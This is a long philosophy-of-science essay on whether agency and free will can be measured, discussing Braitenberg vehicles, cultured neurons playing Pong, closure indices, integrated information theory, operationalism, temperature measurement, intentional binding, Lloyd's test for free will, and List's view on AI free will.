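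The John Templeton Foundation describes a research project based on a similar position. Its premise is that some physical systems can be consistently interpreted as agents, perhaps in more than one way, while others cannot. The project aims to map a system's physical states onto beliefs and goals. If researchers could construct such maps, the range of interpretations a system allowed would be an objective fact about it, even if an observer still had to choose among them.

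## Which features of internal organisation could distinguish an agent?

A cart with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side, will steer towards a lamp. Valentino Braitenberg described vehicles like this in 1984. An observer could predict the cart's path by supposing that it wants to reach the lamp, but the cart has no map and never compares routes. A robot that planned its route on a map might follow exactly the same path. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) uses vehicles like Braitenberg's to separate an observer's "as-if" model of a system from the system's own dynamics.

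Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency. Researchers who infer agency only from what a system does are in effect defining agency as behaviour, so they cannot tell an agent from a mimic. A system can also have a capacity that its behaviour doesn't show. The best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, and a paralysed person's brain can still form plans that her body cannot carry out.

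More varied tests would reveal some of these differences. If someone puts a wall in front of the lamp, the robot will go round it and the cart probably won't. But nobody can test every situation, and even an accurate prediction doesn't explain how the system produced the behaviour. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) make this objection to Dennett's intentional stance in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They distinguish pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals and being the source of one's own acts, and point out that philosophers who discuss responsibility are usually concerned with the last.

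### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan and colleagues propose to look at how a system transforms its inputs into outputs. A Class I system has no memory. Its output *R* is its input *I* multiplied by a gain *α*, plus random error *ε*:

*R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)*

The gain may change over time, but not because of the input. A Class II system has an internal state, so its response can depend on earlier inputs, but it combines them by a fixed rule, *T*:

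*R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)*

Kagan and colleagues suggest that one kind of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing, may work this way. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes. A second rule, *G*, updates it after each output:

*R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t*
*T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)*

They simulated one device of each class. The Class II device was a memristor, whose resistance depends on an internal state *η* between 0 and 1:

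*resistance = R_off × (1 − η) + R_on × η*

Voltage pushes *η* up or down, and *η* fades without it. If *R_off* is 1,000 ohms and *R_on* is 100 ohms, the current at 1 volt is 1.2 milliamperes when *η* is 0.2 and 2.2 milliamperes when *η* is 0.6. The same voltage can therefore produce different currents, depending on the device's history. When the voltage rises and falls repeatedly, a plot of current against voltage traces a loop. The Class III device was a memristor with two additional settings, which slowly adjusted the strength and offset of the incoming signal according to averages of the device's past activity.

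| Simulated device | Class | Output plotted against input | Gain as the input speeds up | Delay behind the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | I | Two straight lines, no loop | Constant | None |
| Memristor | II | A loop that repeats | Settles to a constant | Small and constant |
| Adaptive memristor | III | A loop that drifts | Rises | Grows |

Kagan and colleagues claim only that Class III processing is necessary for agency, not that it is sufficient. They need this caution because the adaptive memristor, a single circuit element with a few slowly changing numbers, meets the condition. If every agent meets it and so do half of the non-agents someone might test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 2. A failure would be much more informative, since it would rule out agency if the condition is necessary. Whether it is necessary depends on how agency is defined. A chess program with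 fixed rules for choosing its moves fails, although Dennett would count it as having beliefs and desires.

The signatures are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. A timer switched the simulated thermostat's gain regardless of input, so the thermostat did not respond to temperature. Many real thermostats turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so the output at 20 degrees depends on which threshold the room crossed last, and the plot of output against temperature has a loop. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are two names for the same kind of controller.

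A drifting loop might also come from a component that is warming up or from a slow Class II system that has not yet settled. The memristor plots show only the last 50 seconds of a 130-second simulation, after the start-up effects had passed, but nobody would know how long to wait with an unfamiliar device.

A more basic difficulty is that the boundary between a state and a rule depends on how someone describes the system. The adaptive memristor's two extra settings follow fixed equations, just as *η* does. If a researcher treats them as internal states, the rule stays fixed and the device moves to Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, but their classes seem to depend on how the observer chooses to describe the system. For example, they put recurrent neural networks in Class III, although a network whose weights stay fixed after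 training changes its state but not its rule.

### Neurons that played Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues reported in *Neuron* that cultures of human and mouse neurons had learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that sells devices in which living neurons grow on an electrode array, so the company has a commercial interest in how people describe such systems. In the experiment, electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and activity in two regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The experiment was based on the idea that neurons organise their activity to make their input more predictable, so the culture received a brief, predictable stimulus after a hit and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss.

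Rallies became longer within about five minutes of play, and cultures that received no such feedback did not show the same improvement. This is better evidence than a drifting loop, because the experimenters changed the consequences of the neurons' activity and the activity changed in response, much as in the test for agents that Kenton and colleagues propose. But the improvement was modest, and a simple process might explain it. Unpredictable stimulation may disrupt the pattern of activity that has just led to a miss, while a hit leaves the pattern intact. Successful patterns would then last longer even if the culture had no goal.

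If the experimenters had swapped the two stimuli, the cultures would probably have learned to miss the ball, whether they were seeking predictable input or merely having their activity disrupted. So hitting the ball was the experimenters' goal, and the cultures' goal was at most to receive predictable input.

The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which caused a dispute. Fuat Balci and a large group of neuroscientists replied in the same journal in 2023 that the results did not justify claims of intelligence or sentience. Kagan and his co-authors had defined "sentient" as responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, and they defended their use of the word. By that definition, the adaptive memristor is arguably sentient too, if a voltage can be a sensory impression. Most readers probably take the word to mean that the neurons feel something,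 and the experiment provided no evidence of that.

### Making and repairing one's own parts

A cell makes the parts that keep it going, which neither a memristor nor a chip does. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) base their theory of agency on this fact in *A Matter of Time*. They call a structure a constraint if it channels a faster process and outlasts it, as an enzyme channels a chemical reaction. An organism's constraints produce and repair one another, a property known as closure. A flame also persists for a while, but it does not build the structures that keep it burning.

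On their theory, closure is not enough for agency. The system must also use internal states that it maintains itself to adjust its dealings with its surroundings in advance, before a future state arrives. To find out whether a system has closure, they propose a test in six steps:

1. State which behaviour is to be explained, over what period, where the system's boundary lies and what it needs to survive.
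2. Identify the constraints, and separate them from the faster processes that they channel.
3. Draw a graph of which parts make, maintain or repair which others, and mark anything that comes from outside.
4. Disturb each proposed constraint, and check that the behaviour changes as the graph predicts and not merely because of general damage.
5. Interrupt a constraint, and see whether the system restores, replaces or bypasses it.
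6. Repeat the analysis with other boundaries, time scales and ways of dividing the system into parts.

A neuron would do well on the fifth step because it replaces its ion channels as they wear out. A conventional processor cannot replace a transistor that burns out. Some memory chips can switch to spare memory cells when others fail, but the manufacturer supplied both the spares and the circuit that switches to them.

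The Semantic Closure Index summarises part of this in one number. It concerns "interpreters", the structures that give signals their effects, such as a receptor that turns the presence of sugar into a change in how a bacterium swims. Each interpreter *i* has a weight *W(i)*, which reflects how much the system's survival depends on it:

*SCI = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i)*

Here *internal(i)* is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the interpreter and 0 if not. *Functional(i)* is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Suppose an organism has three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an experimenter supplies the third. The index is then (5 + 3)/10, or 0.8. A conventional chip would score 0 or close to it, however well it performed, because engineers made and maintain the parts that give its signals their effects.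 The cultures that played Pong would presumably fall in between, since neurons rebuild their own synapses but the laboratory provides the electrodes.

A second measure, the Anticipatory Modulation Index, concerns the future. It measures how much better one can predict an action, *A*, by taking into account an internal state, *I*, that might represent what lies ahead:

*AMI = L(A | S, E, H, V) − L(A | S, E, H, V, I)*

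*L* is the prediction error, *S* is what the sensors register, *E* is the state of the surroundings, *H* is the relevant history and *V* stands for the variables on which survival depends. Suppose an animal either stores food or eats it, and an observer who knows everything except *I* can only guess which. If *L* measures uncertainty in bits, the error is 1. If knowing *I* lets her predict correctly 80 per cent of the time, the error falls to 0.72 and the index is 0.28. Because this could be only a correlation, López-Díaz and Gershenson also ask for an intervention. Disrupting *I* should impair the animal's ability to act in ways that help it survive later, and impair it more than an equal amount of unspecific damage would.

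The index may miss some real anticipation. Horibe and Suzuki describe how the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before the oxygen runs out. The bacterium prepares for the loss of oxygen, but if the present temperature is enough to predict its response, an internal state adds nothing to the prediction and the index is 0.

A similar problem arises for any deterministic planner. If *H* includes enough of the history to determine *I*, an ideal observer could work out *I* from *H*, and the index would again be 0 however far ahead the system planned. An investigator would get a positive score only by leaving something out of the history, so she would need to say what she left out and why.

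López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their measures as preliminary and say that no single index is sufficient. They give profiles for slime moulds, self-reproducing chemical vesicles and xenobots (small constructs that biologists build from living cells), but these are expectations to be tested, not results. They would conclude that the measures were too permissive if, for example, the vesicles scored as strong agents.

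A low closure score is strong evidence against agency if an agent's most basic goal is to go on existing, as Barandiaran's definition holds. It is weak evidence at best under the standard theory of action. Suppose a paralysed woman begins to control a robotic arm through a brain implant. Her score might fall because engineers made and maintain some of the interpreters between her intentions and the arm, but she can do more of what she intends than before. The index seems to measure self-production, which may or may not matter for agency.

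### Integrated information and free will

In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system's organisation also matters more than its behaviour, but the theory starts from consciousness. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole. In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues argue that if the theory is right, people have genuine free will and today's computers have none.

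A system's integrated information is how much it loses when it is cut at its weakest point. Suppose each of two units copies the other's last state, so the pair's present state determines its next one. Cutting the connection in either direction, by replacing its signal with random noise, makes the receiving unit's next state random. Every cut does damage, so the pair is integrated. If only the second unit copies the first, cutting the opposite direction changes nothing because there is no signal there, and the pair's integrated information is zero. For the same reason, it is also zero for any feedforward network, in which signals never return to where they came from.

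In the theory, the main complex is the set of units within a brain that is hardest to divide without loss. The structure of causes and effects within this complex is supposed to be identical to the person's experience, and Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure there is. Tononi and colleagues add that only a maximally integrated whole exists in its own right, and that only what exists in its own right can truly cause anything. They conclude that when a woman raises her hand to ask a question, she, rather than her neurons, causes the movement.

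Tononi and colleagues hold that free will also requires a person to imagine alternatives, weigh reasons, decide and carry out the decision. A man driving along an empty road while absorbed in music is conscious and in control, but he isn't exercising free will until he wonders whether to turn off the road. His freedom depends on being conscious of a choice, and they don't think that chance events in his brain would make him any freer.

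On this view, a computer that simulated the woman's brain in every detail would not share her free will, even if it gave the same reasons and made the same choices. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that each transistor in a digital computer responds to only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so Φ should be very low. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that the computer would divide into many small parts whatever software it ran. Even a brain made of silicon would be conscious, however, if it had nearly the same causal structure as a natural one.

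To check this by measurement, a researcher would need to know how likely each state of the system is to follow any given state. For *n* units that are each on or off, this takes a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns. Three units need 64 entries, and ten need about a million. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so even if each had only two states, its table would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For a human brain with 86 billion neurons, the number of rows would have about 26 billion digits.

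The researcher would have to put the system into each of these states, including states it would never enter by itself. A good wiring diagram would reduce the work, because each neuron responds directly to only some of the others. But she would still have to compare every possible group of neurons, try the ways of cutting each group, and repeat the analysis for units larger than single neurons, which the theory also allows. An exact calculation for a whole brain is therefore infeasible, and researchers have to use approximations.

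Tononi and colleagues propose to compare four hand movements: a reflex after a tap on a tendon, a twitch caused by magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex, a movement made on an urge, as in Libet's experiment, and a movement made to choose a charity after deliberation. They predict that the first two will not originate in the main complex, that the third will originate in a small part of it, and that the fourth will originate in a large part and have a stronger cause.

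Almost any theory predicts that deliberation involves more of the brain than a reflex does, so that result would hardly favour integrated information theory. The theory's prediction about location is a stronger test. Tononi and colleagues place the main complex mainly towards the back of the cortex, but the neurons that Fried and colleagues used to predict urges were in the medial frontal lobe. If interventions showed that decisions begin in the frontal lobe and that the posterior regions only register them, that would be strong evidence against the theory's account of free will.

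Even complete success would not establish that neurons cause nothing, because a neuroscientist could accept every measurement of Φ and still hold that the woman's neurons exist and move her hand. A compatibilist who identifies free will with responsiveness to reasons could add that the simulation has as much free will as the woman does. The paper discloses that Tononi and his co-author Christof Koch have a financial interest in the company Intrinsic Powers.

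### The unfolding objection

According to *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that integrated information theory is outside science. Any network with feedback can be "unfolded" into a feedforward network that produces the same outputs. The theory assigns the feedforward network a Φ of zero, although no one could distinguish the two networks by their behaviour.

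A circuit with feedback can be unfolded into a larger circuit without feedback that gives the same answers for inputs of a fixed length. For example, a single gate can report whether it has received an odd number of 1s by comparing each new digit with its own last output and giving a 1 if they differ. For the input 1, 0, 1, its outputs are 1, 1, 0. Three such gates in a row can do the same job without feedback. The first gate receives the first digit and a 0, and each later gate receives the next digit and the previous gate's output. After three digits, the row gives the same answer as the single gate for all eight possible inputs. A sequence of 1,000 digits would take 1,000 gates. A brain unfolded in this way would be enormous, but it would make the same choices and give the same answers when asked whether it was conscious.

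*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that the objection applies to every theory that ties consciousness to a causal structure regardless of its outward effects. Each behaviour is equally probable whether the system has a high Φ or none, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This includes speech, which is how researchers normally find out what people experience.

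*What we are is more than what we do* replies that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so one should not expect behaviour to settle whether a system is conscious. Supporters can also test the theory in people, whose brains nobody can unfold, by checking, for example, whether integration falls in dreamless sleep and whether damage to the proposed main complex removes the experiences that the theory says it should.

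These results would be much weaker evidence about a computer. In a healthy human brain, integration and the abilities that go with being awake tend to rise and fall together, so the same results would also support a rival theory that the abilities matter instead. The two theories disagree about the unfolded network and the simulated brain, but people also disagree about whether to believe those systems' reports. For that reason, the objection does not show that the unfolded network is conscious or free either.

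### Integrated information in cultured neurons

Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, measured a simplified form of integrated information while neurons learned. They ran 27 experiments on 12 cultures. Two hidden sources, each on or off, determined the probability of a pulse at each of 32 electrodes. Half the electrodes were more likely to deliver a pulse when the first source was on, and the other half when the second was on. Each experiment had 100 sessions of 256 trials, with one trial a second.

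The cultures gradually came to respond differently to the two sources, although they received only the unreliable pulses. Meanwhile, the measure of integration rose to a peak, then fell or levelled off. Its correlation with Bayesian surprise, which is how far new evidence changes a set of beliefs, averaged 0.886 across experiments. Its correlation with how well the cultures' inferred beliefs accounted for the pulses averaged only 0.378 and was negative in 7 of the 27 experiments. Mayama and colleagues suggest that integration accompanies revision of a model and declines once the model works well.

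If so, a high score would not identify the system that performs best, and the same culture would score differently at different stages of learning. But the correlation of 0.886 is hard to interpret. The researchers calculated both quantities from the same recorded spikes, and Bayesian surprise and a related measure of integration each rose with the diversity of the neurons' responses, which may explain part of the correlation. The "beliefs" also come from a mathematical model that treats neural activity as inference, so they may be part of an observer's description of the culture rather than beliefs the culture holds.

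Mayama and colleagues added up a quantity calculated for pairs of electrodes rather than measuring Φ itself. The full theory considers groups of every size. For each session, they used whichever of seven time scales gave the highest value. They state that their results are not direct evidence of consciousness. The cultures also had no way to act, because the pulses arrived regardless of what the neurons did.

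A study of agency would have to give cultured neurons some control, as the Pong experiment did, and then reduce their integration without making them less responsive in general. If they still learned to play as well as before, integration would not be necessary for that kind of control. If they stopped learning, that would suggest that integration contributes to the control, at least in neurons, though a feedforward network could still play the same way without it.

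## Do agency and free will lack any operational link to measurement?

Every measure of agency proposed so far depends on a definition that somebody rejects. It is tempting to conclude that measurement has nothing to do with agency or free will, but people who say so may have any of three worries in mind:

- *No connection.* No possible measurement would make it more or less likely that a person acts, or chooses freely.
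- *A disputed connection.* Measurements do bear on the question, but only through a bridge principle that people with other definitions won't accept.
- *A partly evaluative meaning.* To call a choice free is partly to say that the person deserves praise or blame for it, and no instrument measures what anyone deserves.

Agency has an operational link to measurement, at least in ordinary cases. If a woman knocks over a pedestrian and a recording of her brain at that moment shows a seizure, almost everyone will think it less likely that she acted. Such a link is less plausible for the incompatibilist's requirement that other options were open to her, because nobody can rerun the universe and let her choose again. Some philosophers and scientists have thought that untestable statements like this one are neither true nor false.

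### Operations and verification

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman had a practical reason to distrust concepts that nobody could measure. He created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, at which all existing gauges failed, so he had to work out what a statement about such pressures meant. He was also struck by Einstein's discovery that physicists had never said how to check whether two distant events happen at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his 1927 conclusion: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, known as operationalism, the length of a table is whatever one gets by laying a ruler along it in a specified way.

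The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, held a view similar to Bridgman's, though according to PhilPapers theirs was about sentences rather than words. Under their verification principle, a sentence that is not true or false by definition is meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against it. A strict verificationist might therefore dismiss the incompatibilist's requirement as meaningless.

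That conclusion would be premature, because the verification principle appears to be meaningless by its own standard. It does not seem to be true by definition, and no observation supports it. A sentence can also be tested indirectly, as part of a theory. Overwhelming evidence for a deterministic theory in physics would be evidence that the woman could not have chosen differently in the incompatibilist's sense, even if nobody had rerun her choice.

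One problem with operationalism is that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure can't be wrong. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last meal. This was sensible for his experiments, and he never denied that hunger was a feeling. But if hunger *meant* time since the last meal, a sick rat that refused food after twelve hours would be hungrier than a healthy one that ate greedily after six.

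Scientists also measure one quantity in several ways, such as length with a ruler for a table and with the travel time of light for the distance to the moon. Bridgman accepted that these were strictly two concepts of length, and thought that agreement where both methods work was only a practical reason to use one word. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would then multiply without end, and that science would lose the simple, unified account of nature that scientists seek. Scientists also routinely use new instruments to correct old ones. A surveyor who finds with a laser that her tape measure has stretched concludes that her earlier lengths were wrong, which would make no sense if the tape had defined a different quantity.

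Some useful concepts have only an indirect link to any procedure. Bridgman's example was the stress inside a solid body, which engineers calculate from a theory. He later conceded that his famous sentence was too strong.

A more modest kind of operationalism has survived in psychology. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists used operational definitions to specify which observations they would provisionally treat as signs of a thing, without claiming to capture its whole meaning. An experimenter can therefore count a button press as a choice in a study and still find out later that some presses were not choices. So studying agency requires procedures that researchers can check and correct, but not an operational definition in Bridgman's original sense.

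### Measuring temperature without a standard

Temperature once lacked such procedures. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang has described the difficulty that early makers of thermometers faced. They wanted to infer the temperature, *T*, from the height of a liquid in a tube, *h*:

*T = f(h)*

To find the rule *f*, they would have had to compare heights with known temperatures, and they couldn't know any temperatures without a thermometer. They could mark 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled, and divide the space between into equal steps, but different liquids then gave different answers. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce figures from Chang's book:

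| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

People could start from sensation, since they could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice. Instruments that mostly agreed with these sensations could then correct them. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the bowl feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but a thermometer gives a single reading. The same rough knowledge was also evidence against using water in thermometers, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4°C, so its level in the tube falls while the bath gets hotter.

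But people could not tell by sensation whether mercury or air thermometers were more accurate. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, but it was a good reason to prefer them. Thermodynamics later explained why gas thermometers come close to the true temperature.

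Agreement between different methods mattered even more at temperatures where mercury boils and glass melts. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, his air-furnace measured 21,877 degrees. His figures also made silver about four and a half times as hot at its melting point as at red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that anyone who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. The modern figure for silver's melting point is about 1,760 degrees Fahrenheit. According to Chang, as quoted in NYU's notes, the methods that Wedgwood's critics preferred were as poorly established as his own, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

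For agency, clear cases such as the rat reaching for a lever could play the role that sensation plays for temperature. Everyone also expects certain causes to weaken a person's control, just as they expect fire to heat a pot. A measure of control should fall as a person becomes drunk or heavily sedated, and recover as the drug wears off. Passing that test would not be enough, because muscle tone also falls under sedation. A better measure would also distinguish a compulsive thief from an ordinary one when both are sober and alert.

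Regnault's test is harder to pass. Two researchers who examine the same system should get roughly the same value, but the empowerment of the lamp connected to a Geiger counter depends on what each researcher counts as the lamp's action. Different measures also rank systems differently, whereas the three liquids in the table at least put the baths in the same order. A chess program has more empowerment at its first move than a thermostat, yet it scores zero on the choice condition proposed by Hafez and colleagues, and it would score about zero for making and maintaining its own parts.

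These measures may disagree because "agency" covers several quantities. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black distinguished temperature from the amount of heat, which people had often confused. A spark is much hotter than a bath but contains far less heat. If the ability to affect the world and the ability to maintain oneself are as different as temperature and heat, researchers should give them separate names and not expect their measures to agree.

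### An index of self-control

In *A Pragmatic and Empirical Approach to Free Will*, Lavazza (2017) sets determinism aside and wants to measure the kind of free will that courts and everyday morality rely on. Lavazza broadly follows Dennett, who thinks that people are eligible for punishment if they have a general ability to respond rationally to reasons such as warnings, threats and promises. Dennett adds that differences in this ability can be observed.

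Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes the ability, which he calls "capacity", as a stock of general skills that a person can use without consciously controlling them from moment to moment. He proposes starting with tests of executive function, the mental processes people use to plan, switch tasks and hold back automatic responses. In one common test, the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" printed in green and must name the ink colour. The results would contribute to a free will index, and researchers could then look for the brain activity that accompanies high and low scores.

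Such tests measure speed and accuracy on artificial tasks. To combine them into an index of free will, someone has to decide how much each test counts, and no test result can show which weighting is right. Suppose Anna scores 90 for holding back responses and 50 for planning, while Ben scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, Ben leads by 72.5 to 70. If holding back counts twice as much as planning, Anna leads by about 77 to 68.

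One also has to assume that people who control themselves in the laboratory can do so elsewhere. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. He did well on standard tests of intelligence and reasoning, but he made disastrous decisions in ordinary life, went bankrupt and lost his marriage. Most people would conclude that the tests had missed a defect in his control, which would be impossible if control were simply whatever the tests measure.

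A well-validated index could give many compatibilists good evidence about free will, particularly when a person scores very low, but for an incompatibilist it would be evidence only about self-control.

### Skipping ahead and the feeling of control

Patrick Haggard, a neuroscientist at University College London who had worked with Libet, operationally defined volition as the difference between skipping a trial by choice and skipping it on instruction. Big Questions Online's *Can Neuroscientists Measure Free Will?* reports a 2017 talk in which he described the task. Unlike Libet's, it gave people a reason to act at one moment instead of another. Participants watched motionless dots and earned money by reporting which way the dots went once they started to move, which could take 2 to 200 seconds. Anyone who got bored could skip to the next trial for a much smaller reward. In separate blocks,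 participants could skip only when told to.

Haggard measured how much the scalp voltage varied from one skip to another. Suppose the voltage a second before three skips is −4, −5 and −6 microvolts in one condition and −1, −5 and −9 in the other. The average is −5 in both, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first condition and 4 in the second. Haggard found that the voltage varied less before skips that people chose for themselves, as Khalighinejad and colleagues reported from this kind of task. It varied even less when participants had a limited number of skips and so had more reason to use them carefully. He concluded that the brain goes through a fairly consistent process before a voluntary action.

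The result is more relevant to free will than Libet's, because the decision to skip depends on the value of waiting. But Haggard had to assume that the instructed skips differed because they lacked volition. A person who skips because an experimenter tells her to is also acting voluntarily. She also can't foresee the instruction, so part of the difference may come from having less time to prepare. Haggard said that the will may not be free, though he thinks volition is a real process in the brain. Someone who believes in free will could accept the same recordings, because a consistent process before a choice might be the person's own deliberation.

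Haggard also helped develop a measure that requires no brain recording. In 2002 he, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras asked people to press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and to judge when each event had happened. People judged the press to be later and the tone earlier than when either occurred alone, so the interval seemed shorter. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made a finger twitch before the tone, the two events seemed further apart. Psychologists call the shortening intentional binding, and many have used it to measure how much control people feel. For example, Emilie Caspar and colleagues reported in 2016 that binding was weaker when people harmed someone under orders than when they chose to do it.

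These experiments measure an error in judging time. Researchers must assume that the error comes from acting intentionally, and later results have made this doubtful. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that binding also occurs when a machine presses the key. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found it when people merely watched a virtual hand press a button. Binding may therefore depend largely on the belief that one event caused another. Even a perfect measure of felt control would not measure actual control, since a gambler can wrongly feel that the way he throws the dice affects the result.

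### Lloyd's Turing test for free will

Alan Turing proposed to test whether a machine can think by seeing whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proposes four questions that a person or machine should ask itself:

1. Am I a decider, something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
2. Do I decide by a kind of reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
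3. Can I model, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, anything that truthfully answers yes, yes, yes and no to his four questions is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat is a decider by his definition, but it is too simple to model itself. A computer's operating system can model itself, because it has to allocate memory and processing time to itself as well as to other programs. Lloyd thinks an operating system meets the criteria and need not be conscious to do so.

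The fourth answer should be no because of a mathematical result about prediction. Suppose that every decider answers yes (1) or no (0) within a certain time limit, and that both deciders and questions are numbered. Let *f(d, k)* be decider *d*'s answer to question *k*. If someone had a method that always worked out *f* within the same time limit, she could use it to build a contrary decider, *g*:

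*g(k) = 1 − f(k, k)*

For any number *k*, *g* predicts how decider *k* will answer question *k* and then gives the opposite answer. But *g* is itself a decider, so it has a number too. When it receives the question with its own number, its answer has to be

*g(g) = 1 − g(g)*

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, so no such method exists. Any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. This is true even if every decider is deterministic, which is why Lloyd thinks it explains the feeling of freedom.

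The proof does not show that any particular decision is hard to predict. Lloyd recalls that he used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. People can often predict their own decisions too, so his claim that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying seems too strong.

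As Lloyd says, the test is about whether someone believes she is free, not whether she is. An observer learns little from the answers, because anyone could build a simple device that always answers yes, yes, yes and no. The observer could instead check whether a system can model itself. If it can, that is evidence of a capacity for self-reference, but treating this capacity as free will requires a further premise that Lloyd's mathematics doesn't supply.

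### Does biological agency have a research programme?

Biologists have argued about whether agency can be studied, even apart from free will. In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne say there is no evidence that the concept of agency can advance experiments in the life sciences. They think feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

One of their objections is that a goal can explain what an organism does only if it is linked to something detectable besides the outcome of the behaviour. If a biologist infers a fox's goal from its catching a hare, and then explains the catch by that goal, she has explained nothing. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless the organisms can report their mental states. In the same essay, the philosopher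 Samir Okasha says that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for the ability to respond to a stimulus in different ways.

The essay's author, Philip Ball, is a party to the dispute. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, he accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error in treating agency as a rival theory to natural selection. He regards agency as a phenomenon that evolution produced and that biologists should explain mechanistically. Physicists can describe what happens to the bonds between water molecules when ice melts, and nobody objects to the concept of melting on that account. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict which way a particular hare will turn, or whether a tired fox with cubs to look after will give chase.

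Ball concedes that the objection about detecting goals is a good one, but answers that the fox's decisions depend on circuits in its brain, which researchers can study whether or not it catches anything. Researchers could also avoid the circularity by inferring a goal from one set of observations and using it to predict another. For example, they could infer from a fox's movements that it is trying to catch a hare, then predict that it will run round a fence and resume the chase, even if its earlier movements included no such detour.

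The same test can count against agency. Ball extends his argument to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and compares its "pursuit" of a bacterium to the fox's pursuit of the hare. But phages can't propel themselves and generally drift until they bump into a bacterium, so moving the bacterium would not make a phage change course. A white blood cell, however, crawls towards chemicals that bacteria release. If an experimenter releases such a chemical from the tip of a fine pipette and moves the pipette, the cell turns to follow. If agency is defined as requiring pursuit, these experiments would support counting the white blood cell as an agent and count against the phage.

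DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that the experiment has revealed a feedback mechanism and that calling it agency adds nothing. One answer, from Bourrat and Barron (2026) in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, is that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. That is useful, but less useful than the concept of melting is to physicists, who can measure a melting point and agree on the result. Henry Potter told Quanta Magazine that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to develop empirical indicators for its different dimensions. DiFrisco and Gawne are therefore right that most of the research programme has yet to be built, though the pipette experiment suggests that it could be.

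### Explanations that cannot do without agency

The philosopher Christian List thinks people should decide whether a system has free will the same way scientists decide what else exists, by asking what their best explanations require. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) sets three conditions. The system must be an agent that acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternative possibilities to choose from, and those states must cause its actions. A system meets these conditions if nobody can adequately explain its behaviour without describing it this way.

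List argues that people have free will because the human sciences have to assume that they make choices. Economists explain what people buy by supposing that they compare options and pick one, and historians and judges make similar assumptions. Without these assumptions, the human sciences would have to treat people like molecules in a gas. List doesn't think determinism in a brain or computer would rule out choice, because what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, a committee member's brain might be in either of two microscopic states while she makes up her mind. One state always leads her to raise her arm, and the other never does. Only one outcome is possible given her exact brain state, but both are possible given only that she is making up her mind.

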